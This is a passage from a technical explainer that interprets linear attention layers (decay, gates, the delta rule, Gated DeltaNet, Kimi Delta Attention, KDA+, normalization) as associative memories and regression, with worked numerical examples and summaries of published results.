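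When random nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random weights, replace the linear maps, the optimal layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression, with at most a different step size. The proof requires each function to remain equally likely when its inputs are rotated or its sign is reversed. Under these conditions, the trained weights reflect the input distribution but reveal almost nothing about the functions that produced the targets.

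### An average in place of an inverse

Least squares multiplies the outer-product memory by $C^{-1}$, the inverse of the context's key matrix. The trained layer multiplies it by $\Gamma^{-1}/n$, which is fixed by training. MesaNet, the layer from the previous section that solves a linear system for each query, recomputes its correction as the text goes on. A single linear attention layer cannot do this. Mahankali and colleagues point out that its predictor is at most quadratic in the context's inputs, whereas $C^{-1}$ is a much more complicated function of them.

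When $n$ is large and every context has the same input statistics, $C/n$ and $\Gamma$ are both close to $\Lambda$, so the fixed matrix can replace the inverse. In short contexts $C/n$ varies around $\Lambda$, and the fixed matrix is a compromise between contexts. Suppose $\Lambda$ is the identity and there are ten pairs with ten-entry inputs. The best step size is the average eigenvalue of $C/n$ divided by the average squared eigenvalue, which is 1/2.1. It is below 1 because overshooting along the large eigenvalues would add too much error. This step leaves 52% of the error that an empty memory would make, while least squares leaves none, since ten noiseless pairs determine the map. With 100 pairs, the trained layer's error would fall to 10% of the empty memory's.

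Training on short contexts also has a lasting effect. If the layer trained on ten pairs later receives an unlimited number, its predictions settle at 1/2.1, or 48%, of the correct answer, because $\Gamma$ still allows for the scatter of short contexts. (The layers in these proofs divide the memory by the number of pairs. Without that division, the predictions would keep growing.)

Changing the keys' statistics increases the error more. Zhang and colleagues show that multiplying all inputs by $c$ multiplies the prediction by $c^2$ relative to the correct answer. Doubling the inputs therefore makes the prediction four times too large, while least squares is unaffected.

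Correlations between the entries of the key can also change, and then the correction may do harm. Take the two-pair example and suppose that training has fixed the preconditioner at exactly the inverse key matrix of that text. The layer then answers both queries correctly. In another text the second key is (0.6, −0.8) and everything else is the same:

| Text | Query | Correct value | No correction | Fixed correction |
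| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Original | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Changed | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Changed | (0.6, −0.8) | 2 | 2.6 | 6.08 |

The keys still overlap by 0.6, but the sign of the second coordinate is now reversed, so the matrix that previously removed the crosstalk now adds to it.

More varied training does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues let the variance of each input entry differ between contexts, drawing it from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For long contexts, the trained layer's predictions average one third of the correct answer. The optimal scaling factor is the mean of the squared variances divided by the mean of their cubes, or 2/6, because contexts with large variances dominate the loss. An entry with variance $\lambda$ then contributes $\lambda/3$ times what it should, which is correct only when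 the variance is 3. About 95% of the variances drawn are smaller. A transformer with the GPT-2 architecture did better when trained on such data, but it was still less accurate than least squares once the variances were nine times as large as in training.

Changes in the targets are less harmful. If the inputs keep their distribution and the contexts are long enough, the layer's error stays close to that of the best linear predictor, even when the targets are noisy or nonlinear.

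A stack of layers can partly adapt to the context. A layer that uses the inputs as both keys and values has the key matrix $C$ as its memory, and it can replace each input $x$ with $x - \gamma C x$. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. In the two-pair example, $\gamma = 0.3$ changes the eigenvalues of the key matrix from 1.6 and 0.4 to about 0.43 and 0.31, so a single step size suits both directions. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained stacks of linear attention layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps, and that gradient descent with this extra transformation matched them closely.

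### The same algorithm without keys and queries

Training can also produce this algorithm in a network that has no attention layer. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, studied recurrent networks whose memory is a vector. At each token, the network multiplies each entry of this vector by its own fixed factor and adds a product of two linear functions of the token. It then computes the output by multiplying two linear functions of the vector. Entries with a factor of 1 accumulate these products, so together they can hold the outer-product memory, and the query can be held in entries with a factor of 0, which depend only on the current token.

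They trained such networks on contexts of 12 pairs with three-entry inputs and targets. The final loss was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the best single gradient step. The weights are hard to interpret because many settings compute the same function, so they expanded what the network does with a single token into a polynomial. When a token reads the pair it has just written, a gradient step gives $\eta \, y_1 (x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2)$ for the first target, and the best $\eta$ is 0.0676. The trained networks had coefficients of 0.0681, 0.0682 and 0.0682 for the three terms, and all the other coefficients together had a norm of about 0.006.

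The result does not extend to every recurrent network. The LSTM, an older gated design, could in principle imitate a linear attention layer but did not learn to. The GRU, a simpler gated design, cannot imitate one. With enough parameters, however, nonlinear networks of these types predicted better than one gradient step, and the GRU did best. Good performance on in-context regression is therefore weak evidence that a network implements one gradient step.

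### Pairing a token with its successor

In these experiments the researchers put each input and its target into the same token. Ordinary text has no such tokens. A language model has to predict the next token, but a standard layer computes both the key and the value from the current token.

Wang and colleagues illustrate recall with a text that mentions "Hakuna Matata" and later repeats "Hakuna", after which a model that remembers the phrase should predict "Matata". Let the text be "Hakuna Matata Hakuna", and let the two words have orthogonal unit vectors $H$ and $M$. The table shows what the additive memory stores when the key comes from the same token as the value, and when it comes from the previous token.

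| Token | Key from the same token | Key from the previous token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hakuna | $H \to H$ | nothing |
| Matata | $M \to M$ | $H \to M$ |
| Hakuna | $H \to H$ | $M \to H$ |
| Answer to the query $H$ | $2H$ | $M$ |

The same-token memory returns the word the model has just read, and a trained value matrix cannot fix this. The matrix could turn the value for "Hakuna" into $M$, but the layer would then return $M$ even in a text where another word had followed "Hakuna".

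Many recurrent language models solve this by computing the key with a short convolution over the last few tokens:

$$k_t = w_0 W^K e_t + w_1 W^K e_{t-1} + \dots$$

With $w_0 = 0$, $w_1 = 1$ and no further terms, the key comes from the previous token alone. Wang and colleagues prove that one linear attention layer with this filter solves the recall task if all the tokens have orthogonal vectors. The one-layer models in their recall experiments had a filter of length two. The filter can also mix the two pairings. With $w_0 = 0.2$ and $w_1 = 0.8$, the answer to the query $H$ is $0.4H + 0.8M$, so the correct word, $M$, is still the stronger component. According to several earlier papers that Wang and colleagues cite, purely recurrent language models become much worse without short convolutions.

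An earlier layer can do the same job by copying one token's content into its neighbour. Von Oswald and colleagues trained two attention layers on sequences in which inputs and targets alternated as separate tokens. The trained model matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before its loss fell to that level, the first layer's output became sensitive to the next token, which suggests that this layer had learned to merge each input with its target. Training succeeded only when the first layer used softmax. These layers could also attend to later tokens, whereas in a language model each token has to copy from the one before it.

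A third option is to change the index in the update itself. In *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, Zhang and colleagues store $v_t$ under $k_{t-1}$ and leave out the first write, since the first token has no predecessor. In the additive layer this is the same as a convolution with weights 0 and 1. They point out that the usual pairing does not look into the future either, but that it serves a different objective. The difference is clearest under the delta rule, where the two versions write the errors

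$$v_t - W_{t-1} k_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_t - W_{t-1} k_{t-1}$$

The error on the left measures how well the memory reconstructs the current token's value from that token's key. The error on the right measures how well it would have predicted that value one token earlier. Models with the shifted pairing were competitive in language modelling and better at adding numbers longer than those in training. They also used normalized step sizes, so these scores alone do not show how much the shift contributed.

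### Which pairs do language models store?

The 2025 recall proof shows that pairing each token with its successor is sufficient for recall, and the 2026 work on index shifts shows which objective each pairing serves. Neither result determines what a particular pretrained model stores, because its slow weights can combine the available tokens in many ways. For example, a four-token filter could weight the current token most heavily in one layer and the previous token most heavily in the next.

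Above the first layer, the indices in the formula don't reliably show which words a layer associates, because each token's vector also contains information that earlier layers took from other tokens. A layer that computes $k_t$ and $v_t$ from the same vector can still associate a word with its successor if the key uses the vector's information about the previous word and the value uses its information about the current one.

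Recall scores do not answer this question either. If a purely recurrent model correctly repeats a list of random words, it must have stored associations between them, but its score does not show which layers stored them or whether the keys stood for single words or longer phrases.

One can identify the pairs directly by changing a single token of a text and recording which keys and values change in each layer. If replacing the previous token changes $k_t$ strongly and $v_t$ hardly at all, while replacing the current token does the reverse, the layer pairs each token with the next one. Von Oswald and colleagues applied a version of this sensitivity test to their two-layer model. For a bare first layer, one can also work out the pairs from the two weight products and the filter weights.

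Knowing the keys and values does not fully determine the regression. Multiplying all the keys by an invertible matrix and the queries by its transposed inverse leaves every output of the bare layer unchanged, but it changes the key matrix and therefore the least-squares prediction for each query. Suppose the inputs are single numbers with variance 4, and the trained layer uses $x$ as its key and $x/4$ as its query. On long texts, with the memory divided by the number of pairs, its predictions are correct. But fitting least squares to the recorded keys and values and applying the result to the recorded query gives only a quarter of the correct value, because the factor of 1/4 in the query already divides by the key variance, and least squares divides by it again. Using $x/2$ for both key and query would give the same layer outputs and the correct least-squares prediction. So before comparing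 a trained layer with a regression, one has to establish which query the layer uses to look up a given key.

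## Accounting for decay and gates

Most current linear attention layers shrink their memory before each write:

$$W_t = \lambda_t W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

The factor $\lambda_t$ lies between 0 and 1. RetNet, an early layer of this kind, uses the same $\lambda$ for every token, while Mamba-2 computes $\lambda_t$ from the current token, making the factor a gate. The layer is still an exact associative memory with this factor, but its update can now be interpreted as regression in two different ways.

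### A weight on every write

Substituting the formula for $W_{t-1}$ into the update, then the one for $W_{t-2}$, and so on back to the first token, gives

$$W_t = \sum_{i \le t} g_{i,t} \, v_i k_i^\top, \qquad g_{i,t} = \lambda_{i+1} \lambda_{i+2} \cdots \lambda_t$$

The memory is still a sum of one outer product per token, but each outer product now has a weight $g_{i,t}$, the product of all decay factors applied since it was written. The newest has weight 1. The output is $\sum_i g_{i,t} \, v_i (k_i^\top q_t)$, so we can still calculate each token's contribution exactly if we have recorded the gates along with the keys and values.

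In the two-pair example with a decay of 0.5, the memory after the second token is $0.5 \cdot (1, 0) + 2 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 1.6)$. It returns 1.7 for the first key, of which 0.5 is the decayed stored value and 1.2 is crosstalk. For the second key it returns 2.3, of which 0.3 is crosstalk. The order of the tokens now matters. If the pairs are reversed, the memory ends at (1.6, 0.8) and returns 1.6 for both keys.

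Decay also keeps crosstalk from growing with the length of the text. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.99, the keys are random unit vectors with 128 entries, and the values have norm one. The norm of the crosstalk on the newest pair then levels off at 0.62, whereas in the purely additive layer it reaches 8.8 after 10,000 tokens. But old values fade while the crosstalk stays the same, so once a pair is more than about 47 tokens old, the crosstalk is larger than what remains of its value.

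### Weighted regression or a penalty on size

Wang and colleagues derive the decayed layer from least squares with weights that favour recent pairs. The loss is $\frac{1}{2} \sum_i g_{i,t} |v_i - W k_i|^2$, and its minimum is

$$\Big( \sum_i g_{i,t} \, v_i k_i^\top \Big) \Big( \sum_i g_{i,t} \, k_i k_i^\top \Big)^{-1}$$

The first factor is the decayed layer's memory. As with plain linear attention, replacing the second factor with the identity gives exactly this layer, as does taking one batch gradient step on the weighted loss, starting from an empty memory.

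The missing inverse matters even more here. In the example, the weighted key matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.86 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying (1.7, 1.6) by its inverse gives (1, 1.75), the same row as without decay. Wang and colleagues point out that the weights are irrelevant whenever a linear map can fit every pair, because the loss is then zero at the same place for any weights. With 128-entry keys, this is true of the first 128 tokens if their keys are linearly independent. In the regression, a lower weight means that a pair counts for less when it conflicts with others. If one key arrives with value 1 and then with value 3, weighted least squares with a decay of 0.5 returns 2.33 instead of the plain average, 2.

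In the layer, a lower weight shrinks the answer whether or not the pairs conflict. The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), with values 1 and 2, are orthogonal, so the additive layer matches least squares. With a decay of 0.5, the layer returns 0.5 for the first key, while weighted least squares still returns 1. For the conflicting pairs, the layer returns 3.5, which is more than either value.

Decay does correct one fault of the additive memory, which is that its size relative to the least-squares solution grows in proportion to the length of the text. If unit keys are spread evenly over $d$ directions and $\lambda$ is constant, the decayed memory settles at $1/((1-\lambda)d)$ times the weighted least-squares solution. For $d = 128$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, this factor is 0.78, and it stays there as the text gets longer.

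Irie and Gershman give the second reading, in which the decay acts on the memory and says nothing about the data. They list the layer's loss for a single token as

$$- v_t^\top W k_t + \frac{1-\lambda_t}{2} |W|^2$$

The gradient at $W_{t-1}$ is $-v_t k_t^\top + (1-\lambda_t) W_{t-1}$, and subtracting it from $W_{t-1}$ gives the decayed update. The first term comes from the inner-product loss, which has no minimum by itself. The second comes from the penalty on the size of $W$, which gives the total loss a minimum at $v_t k_t^\top / (1-\lambda_t)$. If a text keeps repeating the pair (1, 0) → 1 and the decay is 0.5, the answer therefore approaches 2 instead of growing without limit.

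Both readings describe the update exactly, but each treats it as a partial solution to a different problem, with a different optimum. Solving the weighted regression completely would leave the layer holding (1, 1.75) after the second token. Completely minimising Irie and Gershman's loss for that token would leave it holding (2.4, 3.2), which returns 4 for the newest key and retains nothing of the first pair.

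One objective does contain both ideas and has the decayed memory as its exact minimum:

$$- \sum_{i \le t} g_{i,t} \, v_i^\top W k_i + \tfrac{1}{2} |W|^2$$

The weights are on the data and the penalty is on the memory, but there is still no error term. The strength of the penalty also depends partly on convention. *SDG* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the result of a decay step as the matrix that minimises its squared distance from the old memory plus a penalty on its size. A decay of 0.5 then corresponds to a penalty coefficient of 1, while the coefficient in Irie and Gershman's loss is 0.5 because that loss describes a single gradient step.

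### Scalar gates

A scalar gate is one number per token that multiplies the whole matrix. It scales the writes of earlier tokens but not the token's own write, so how much of the earlier text remains depends on later tokens' gates. For example, a gate near zero at the start of a new document clears almost everything written before it.

In *Gating is Weighting*, Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025) analyze in-context regression with gated linear attention. They fix the slow weights much as in the hand-built gradient step, so that the keys and queries contain only inputs and the values contain only targets. With a scalar gate, the layer takes one preconditioned gradient step on a weighted squared loss, in which each example's weight is the product of the gates after it.

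They then put examples from several linear maps, or tasks, into one context, followed by a query from a task correlated with them. If the earlier tasks are uncorrelated with each other and have the same number of examples, the best weight for each task is proportional to its correlation with the query's task. A scalar gate can approach these weights only if the more relevant tasks come later, because it can never give an older write more weight than a newer one.

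Suppose the first task has a correlation of 0.8 with the query's task and the second has 0.2. The ideal weights are 4 to 1 in favour of the first. A scalar gate does best by leaving the weights equal, which makes the layer plain linear attention. In a long context without noise, equal weights explain 50% of the target's variance and the ideal weights explain 68%.

In Li and colleagues' experiments with two tasks, trained layers with scalar gates reached the theoretical optimum only when the second task was at least as relevant as the first. To reach it, they also needed special tokens marking the end of each task. Without these tokens, the gates depended on randomly drawn examples, so the weights varied from one context to the next and the layers performed worse.

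The restriction to recency applies to layers that write every value at full strength. The mLSTM, another layer in Irie and Gershman's comparison, also multiplies each write by a factor $\eta_i$ computed from that write's token, so the weight becomes $\eta_i \, g_{i,t}$ and an early write can outweigh a later one. But the layer computes $\eta_i$ when it writes, before it has processed the query that will determine which task was relevant.

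### Vector gates

A vector gate has a separate factor for each key channel, that is, for each column of the memory. If $D_t$ is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the update and its unrolled form are

$$W_t = W_{t-1} D_t + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad W_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i \, (k_i \odot g_{i,t})^\top$$

Now $g_{i,t}$ is a vector containing each channel's product of later gates, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The state can still be interpreted as an associative memory, but later tokens gradually change the key under which a value is stored.

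For example, a memory whose only entry is the value 2 stored under the key (0.6, 0.8) is the row (1.2, 1.6). A gate of (1, 0.25) turns it into (1.2, 0.4), which is the value 2 stored under the key (0.6, 0.2).

| Query | Answer before the gate | Answer after the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| (0, 1) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1.04 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.72 |

The pair has kept all of its influence on the first query, a quarter on the second and 52% on the third. It has also started to affect the fourth, which was orthogonal to its key. No single weight on the example could produce these results. Li and colleagues' first theorem therefore replaces the list of one weight per example with a table of weights, one for each combination of example and coordinate. Ordinary weighted least squares is no longer the right comparison. The penalty interpretation still holds unchanged,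 because each column has its own penalty.

A gate can also act on value channels, the rows of the memory. Each row then has its own history of decay, and because least squares treats the rows separately, each output entry comes from its own weighted regression. Li and colleagues prove that gates of this kind remove the restriction to recency. Their construction writes the same target into several rows and lets a trained readout combine them. Suppose one row never decays and another is cleared when the second task begins. The first row contains both tasks and the second only the later one, so subtracting the second from the first leaves the earlier task. In their experiment with the more relevant task first, a layer with vector gates reached the optimum, which the scalar gate had not reached.

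All of these theorems assume that keys and values have fixed, separate roles, and the results about the best weights also assume normally distributed inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the slow weights in this way may not capture everything that layers used in practice can do.

### Gates that read the memory

The gates described so far depend on the current token's vector or on the last few tokens' vectors. These vectors may contain information from earlier layers, but the gates don't depend on the memory matrix they shrink. So for fixed token vectors, a layer's memory after a chunk of text is a linear function of its memory before the chunk, plus a constant. The delta rule preserves this property because the error it writes depends linearly on the memory.

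In the LSTM, the gates depend on the network's previous output as well as the input. Irie and Gershman note that removing the dependence on the previous output lets software process all tokens in parallel during training, but leaves the network unable to perform some computations.

If the gate depends on the memory, the recurrence is no longer linear. With a gate of $1/(1 + |W_{t-1}|)$, a memory of (1, 0) shrinks to (0.5, 0), but a memory of (2, 0) shrinks to about (0.67, 0) instead of the (1, 0) that a linear update would give. One can still record the gates from a particular run and write the final memory as a weighted sum. But each weight now depends on everything the layer wrote before, so subtracting a token's weighted outer product no longer gives the memory the layer would have had without that write.

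Deng and colleagues restrict such feedback to the boundaries between chunks of 64 tokens. Their method compares the memory before and after a chunk, uses the difference to compute a separate decay factor for every entry, and applies these factors before the next chunk. Within a chunk, the layer works as before. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, adding this method to four existing layers lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.10 to 0.58 and raised average accuracy on six retrieval tasks by 0.4 to 0.8 points. For three of the four layers, training ran at 85% to 89% of its former speed.

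Most of this gain does not seem to come from reading the memory. In one control, Deng and colleagues computed the boundary gate from what the chunk would have written into an empty memory. Gated DeltaNet alone averaged 31.28% on the retrieval tasks, compared with 31.91% with the full method added and 31.89% with the control. On tests that hide facts in a long text, the averages were 49.6% for Gated DeltaNet alone, 55.7% with the full method and 55.0% with the control. A fixed decay at each boundary lowered both scores below the original layer's, so the gate has to vary with the text. But there is little evidence so far that it needs to depend on what the memory already holds.

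### Gated DeltaNet

Gated DeltaNet combines decay with the delta rule:

$$W_t = \lambda_t W_{t-1} + \beta_t \, (v_t - \lambda_t W_{t-1} k_t) \, k_t^\top$$

The layer first shrinks the memory and then corrects what the shrunken memory returns for the new key. In the example, with a decay of 0.5 and $\beta = 1$, the memory (1, 0) shrinks to (0.5, 0), which returns 0.3 for the second key instead of 2. The layer writes the missing 1.7, and the resulting memory, (1.52, 1.36), returns exactly 2.

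Irie and Gershman also list an alternative that measures the error before the decay:

$$W_t = \lambda_t W_{t-1} + (v_t - W_{t-1} k_t) \, (\beta_t k_t)^\top$$

The undecayed memory returns 0.6 for the second key, so this version writes only 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. But decay has already halved that 0.6 to 0.3, so the new memory, (1.34, 1.12), returns 0.3 + 1.4 = 1.7 instead of 2.

| Method, with a decay of 0.5 | Memory | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0.6, 0.8) |
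| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear attention with decay | (1.7, 1.6) | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet, error after decay | (1.52, 1.36) | 1.52 | 2 |
| Alternative, error before decay | (1.34, 1.12) | 1.34 | 1.70 |
| Weighted least squares | (1, 1.75) | 1 | 2 |

The two error-correcting versions are related by a change of scale. If the alternative receives the value $v_t / \lambda_t$ and the step size $\lambda_t \beta_t$, it performs the update

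$$\lambda_t W_{t-1} + \lambda_t \beta_t \Big( \frac{v_t}{\lambda_t} - W_{t-1} k_t \Big) k_t^\top$$

and multiplying out the brackets gives Gated DeltaNet. In the example, the alternative needs the value 4 and the step size 0.5. Its error is then 3.4, half of which is the same 1.7. A network that can scale its values and step sizes by the gate can therefore implement either version. This also means that a researcher who records keys, values and gates has to know which formula the software uses before calculating any errors, since the same numbers mean different things in each.

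Gated DeltaNet's update is easiest to understand as two regression steps. The decay first shrinks the memory, which is a step on the size penalty, and the write is then an ordinary delta-rule step from the shrunken memory. When $\beta$ is below 1, the penalty leaves a permanent bias. For example, if a text repeats one pair indefinitely, the ungated delta rule converges to the correct value, but Gated DeltaNet with a decay of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.5$ converges to two thirds of it.

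In the example, decay moves the older answer closer to the correct value of 1, from 1.84 under the ungated delta rule to 1.52, but only because of the values chosen. If the first value were 5 instead of 1, the ungated rule would return 4.4 for the older key and Gated DeltaNet would return 2.8, where the correct value is 5. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) describes the general trade-off between the delta rule, which edits only what overlaps with the new key, and the gate, which clears stale content by shrinking everything.

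As in DeltaNet, the unrolled form still applies if we replace each value with a scaled error, $u_i = \beta_i (v_i - \lambda_i W_{i-1} k_i)$. In the example, the answer for the older key is $0.5 \cdot 1 + 1.7 \cdot 0.6 = 1.52$. In terms of the original values, this is $0.32 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 2$. The first value's weight has fallen to 0.32 because the gate halved it and the later write then erased 36% of what remained.

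### Kimi Delta Attention and unstable memories

Kimi Delta Attention replaces the scalar gate with a vector gate on key channels:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} D_t + \beta_t \, (v_t - W_{t-1} D_t k_t) \, k_t^\top$$

When all entries of the gate are equal, the layer is Gated DeltaNet. In the example, the first key uses only the first channel, so a gate of (0.5, 1) gives the same result as Gated DeltaNet, (1.52, 1.36). A gate of (1, 0.5) does not decay the first pair and gives the ungated result, (1.84, 1.12). The layer can forget some kinds of content and keep others if training has placed them in different channels. Cerruti and colleagues compared several linear attention layers and training methods in models with 350 million parameters, and Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest validation loss.

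Gated DeltaNet-2, also from 2026, goes one step further. In Kimi Delta Attention, $\beta_t$ sets both how much old content a write removes and how much of the new value it stores. Gated DeltaNet-2 uses two vectors of gates instead, $b_t$ for erasing and $w_t$ for writing:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} D_t + \big( w_t \odot v_t - W_{t-1} D_t (b_t \odot k_t) \big) \, k_t^\top$$

The layer reads old content with the gated key $b_t \odot k_t$ but removes it along the original key $k_t$. *KDA+* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch can make the memory grow.

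The memory row (0.8, −0.6) and the key (0.6, 0.8) are orthogonal, so the memory returns 0 for this key and there is nothing to erase. With erase gates of (0.9, 0.1), the gated key is (0.54, 0.08), and reading with it gives 0.384. Subtracting 0.384 times the original key from the row leaves about (0.57, −0.91). The row's length has grown from 1 to 1.07, and it now returns −0.38 for the original key instead of 0.

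Zhang and colleagues prove that erasing can lengthen some memories whenever the gated key and the original key are not parallel. For some sequences of keys and gates, the memory grows without limit after a single write, even though every gate is strictly between 0 and 1. With unit keys and $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, the memories of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention can grow only through new writes.

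In the regression view, a plain gradient step on the squared loss always reads and erases along the same direction. The erasing step of Gated DeltaNet-2 is not the plain gradient of any loss, because the second derivatives of a loss form a symmetric matrix, and $(b_t \odot k_t) k_t^\top$ is symmetric only when $b_t \odot k_t$ and $k_t$ are parallel.

The growth also occurs in practice. When Zhang and colleagues trained Gated DeltaNet-2 models on sequences of 64,000 tokens, the loss became undefined in 3 of 8 pretraining runs and 4 of 8 post-training runs. They then replayed the text that had triggered one failure, kept the first 64 writes and set all later ones to zero. The memories of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention decayed, but Gated DeltaNet-2's kept growing.

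The runs that did not fail are more troubling for interpretability. One finished pretraining with a finite loss even though an entry of a memory matrix had exceeded $10^{36}$. In the replayed failure, nearly all of the memory's magnitude was in a single direction well before the numbers overflowed, so the matrix had in effect become one outer product. A normal training loss therefore does not guarantee that a memory still holds many separate associations, and checking this requires inspecting the matrix.

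Zhang and colleagues propose KDA+, a layer that multiplies the key by the square root of the erase gate and uses the result, $\sqrt{b_t} \odot k_t$, for both reading and erasing. With this modified key, the correction is again a gradient step on a squared loss. The layer also adds a second write that does not depend on any error, to make up for what the modified key no longer stores.

In purely recurrent models with about 1.6 billion parameters, KDA+ averaged 11.6% on retrieval tests at 128,000 tokens, compared with 10.0% for Kimi Delta Attention and 4.8% for Gated DeltaNet-2. Kimi Delta Attention had the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text. The main comparison used one random initialization per model, so the evidence is stronger for stable erasing than for separate erase and write gates.

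### A Bayesian argument for forgetting

One can object that gates are ad hoc because designers added them to improve results and looked for a theory afterwards. Wang and colleagues agree about this history and offer recency-weighted regression as the missing justification. They explain what a given set of weights does, but assume that old pairs should count for less.

Bonnet, Lohoff and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models*, try to derive the forgetting. They treat the memory as a belief about an unknown matrix that turns keys into values, and each key-value pair as a noisy observation of that matrix. Under Bayes' rule, every observation makes the belief more certain. After a long text, the belief is so certain that the layer can hardly learn from new pairs.

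To prevent this, Bonnet and colleagues would base the belief on only the last $N$ tokens. That would mean removing the evidence of the token that has just left the window, which a layer of fixed size no longer has. They approximate it by discarding a fraction $1/N$ of all accumulated evidence at every step and returning to the prior belief by the same fraction. The share that remains is the gate:

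$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{N}$$

A decay of 0.5 corresponds to a window of 2 tokens, and a decay of 0.99 to a window of 100.

If all observations are equally noisy and the prior belief is centred on zero, the mean of the resulting belief is

$$W_t = \Big( \sum_i g_{i,t} \, v_i k_i^\top \Big) \Big( \sum_i g_{i,t} \, k_i k_i^\top + a I \Big)^{-1}$$

where $a$ is the strength of the prior relative to one observation. This is recency-weighted least squares with a ridge term that does not decay, so it combines the weighting with a penalty on size.

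The value of $a$ determines which earlier result the output resembles. With $a = 0.01$, the example gives (1.01, 1.72), close to weighted least squares. With $a = 100$, it gives (1.68, 1.58) after multiplying by 100, close to the decayed layer's (1.7, 1.6). Bonnet and colleagues identify Mamba-2 with the large-$a$ limit, in which the layer forgets so fast that evidence never builds up enough to matter relative to the prior.

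This argument answers the objection only in part. It explains why forgetting takes the form of multiplication by a number below 1 and gives that number a meaning, but it does not determine how large the window should be. Bonnet and colleagues follow common practice and use the slow weights to compute $N$ from each token, so the gates are still learned in training.

Deng and colleagues offer a different justification, based on noise. If an entry of the memory is the sum of useful content and unrelated interference, multiplying it by the fraction of its mean square that comes from the useful content brings it closest to that content on average. When interference makes up half of the mean square, the entry should shrink by half. This too describes an ideal, because a trained gate has no separate access to the two parts.

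Bonnet and colleagues tested their account by building Palimpsa, a layer that tracks how much evidence each memory entry has accumulated and changes well-supported entries less. It avoids the matrix inverse by ignoring correlations between key channels. When they trained it on a recall task, the results matched what the Bayesian reading of the gate predicts. The window implied by its gates grew rapidly at first, and the loss started to fall once the window was long enough for the task.

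The results on language were mixed. With 760 million parameters, the better version of Palimpsa averaged 52.3% on common-sense tasks, against 51.8% for the same layer without the tracking and 51.5% for Gated DeltaNet. Bonnet and colleagues also replaced 8 layers of a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model and trained it further. On a test of following chains of variable assignments, the modified model's accuracy at 4,000 tokens was 33.5%, compared with 59.6% for a Mamba-2 model that had the same extra training. At 32,000 tokens, the modified model was more accurate, with 24.4% against 14.9%.

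The right amount of forgetting also depends on the task. Irie and Gershman report that Gated DeltaNet outperforms the ungated version in language modelling, but that the decay made results worse in unpublished experiments on learning to play certain games.

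## Accounting for normalization

In practice, linear attention layers also rescale some of their vectors, and "normalization" can refer to several different operations. The original linear transformer divides each output by the attention denominator, the sum of all scores for the query, which turns the layer into a different kind of regression. DeltaNet rescales every key and query before using it, which leaves the matrix memory intact. Mamba-2 rescales the vector it reads from the memory, which discards that vector's original length.

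Schlag and colleagues use "sum normalization" to mean dividing a key by the sum of its entries, but *REGLA* (Lu, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the attention denominator.

### The attention denominator

A layer with a denominator keeps a running sum of its keys, $z_t = \sum_{i \le t} k_i$, beside the matrix $W_t$:

$$y_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} v_i \, (k_i^\top q_t)}{\sum_{i \le t} k_i^\top q_t} = \frac{W_t q_t}{z_t^\top q_t}$$

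The running sum $z_t$ is also an additive memory. If a layer stored the number 1 under every key, its memory would be $\sum_i 1 \cdot k_i^\top = z_t^\top$. The output is therefore the ratio of two readouts, one from a memory of values and one from a memory of ones.

In the two-pair example, $z = (1.6, 0.8)$. The query (1, 0) reads 2.2 from the stored values and 1.6 from $z$, which stores a 1 for each key, so the output is 2.2/1.6, or 1.375. For the query (0.6, 0.8), the output is 2.6/1.6, or 1.625. Doubling a query doubles both readouts and leaves the output unchanged. Multiplying by a matrix would double the output, so no single matrix maps this layer's queries to its outputs. However, adding $z_t^\top$ to the memory matrix as an extra row gives a matrix that produces both the numerator and the denominator, so the layer differs from an associative memory only in the final division.

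Zhang and colleagues point out in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* that $z_t$ is tracked separately and does not follow from the inner-product loss that gives the update of $W_t$. The same loss with every target set to 1 does give the update of $z_t$, but neither loss accounts for the division.

A different regression does. For a given query, consider the constant vector $c$ that minimises

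$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \le t} (k_i^\top q_t) \, | v_i - c |^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $c \sum_i k_i^\top q_t = \sum_i v_i \, (k_i^\top q_t)$, so the best constant is the layer's output. Statisticians call this a kernel smoother, or Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which averages the stored values and weights each by the similarity of its key to the query. Wang and colleagues derive softmax attention this way for keys and queries of length one. They require the similarity to fall as the distance between key and query grows. The plain dot product meets that condition too, because for such vectors it equals $1 - \frac{1}{2}|k - q|^2$.

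The unnormalized layer only approximates a regression, but with a denominator and positive scores it solves one exactly. The fitted model is just a single constant, fitted separately for each query. As long as no score is negative, each entry of the output lies between the smallest and largest stored values of that entry.

The denominator also corrects some faults of the unnormalized layer. If a text repeats the pair (1, 0) → 1, the output stays at 1 instead of growing to 2 and then 3. If the numerator and denominator decay at the same rate, the output doesn't shrink, and older pairs only count for less in the average. With a decay of 0.5, storing the values 1 and then 3 under one key gives 2.33, the same as recency-weighted least squares.

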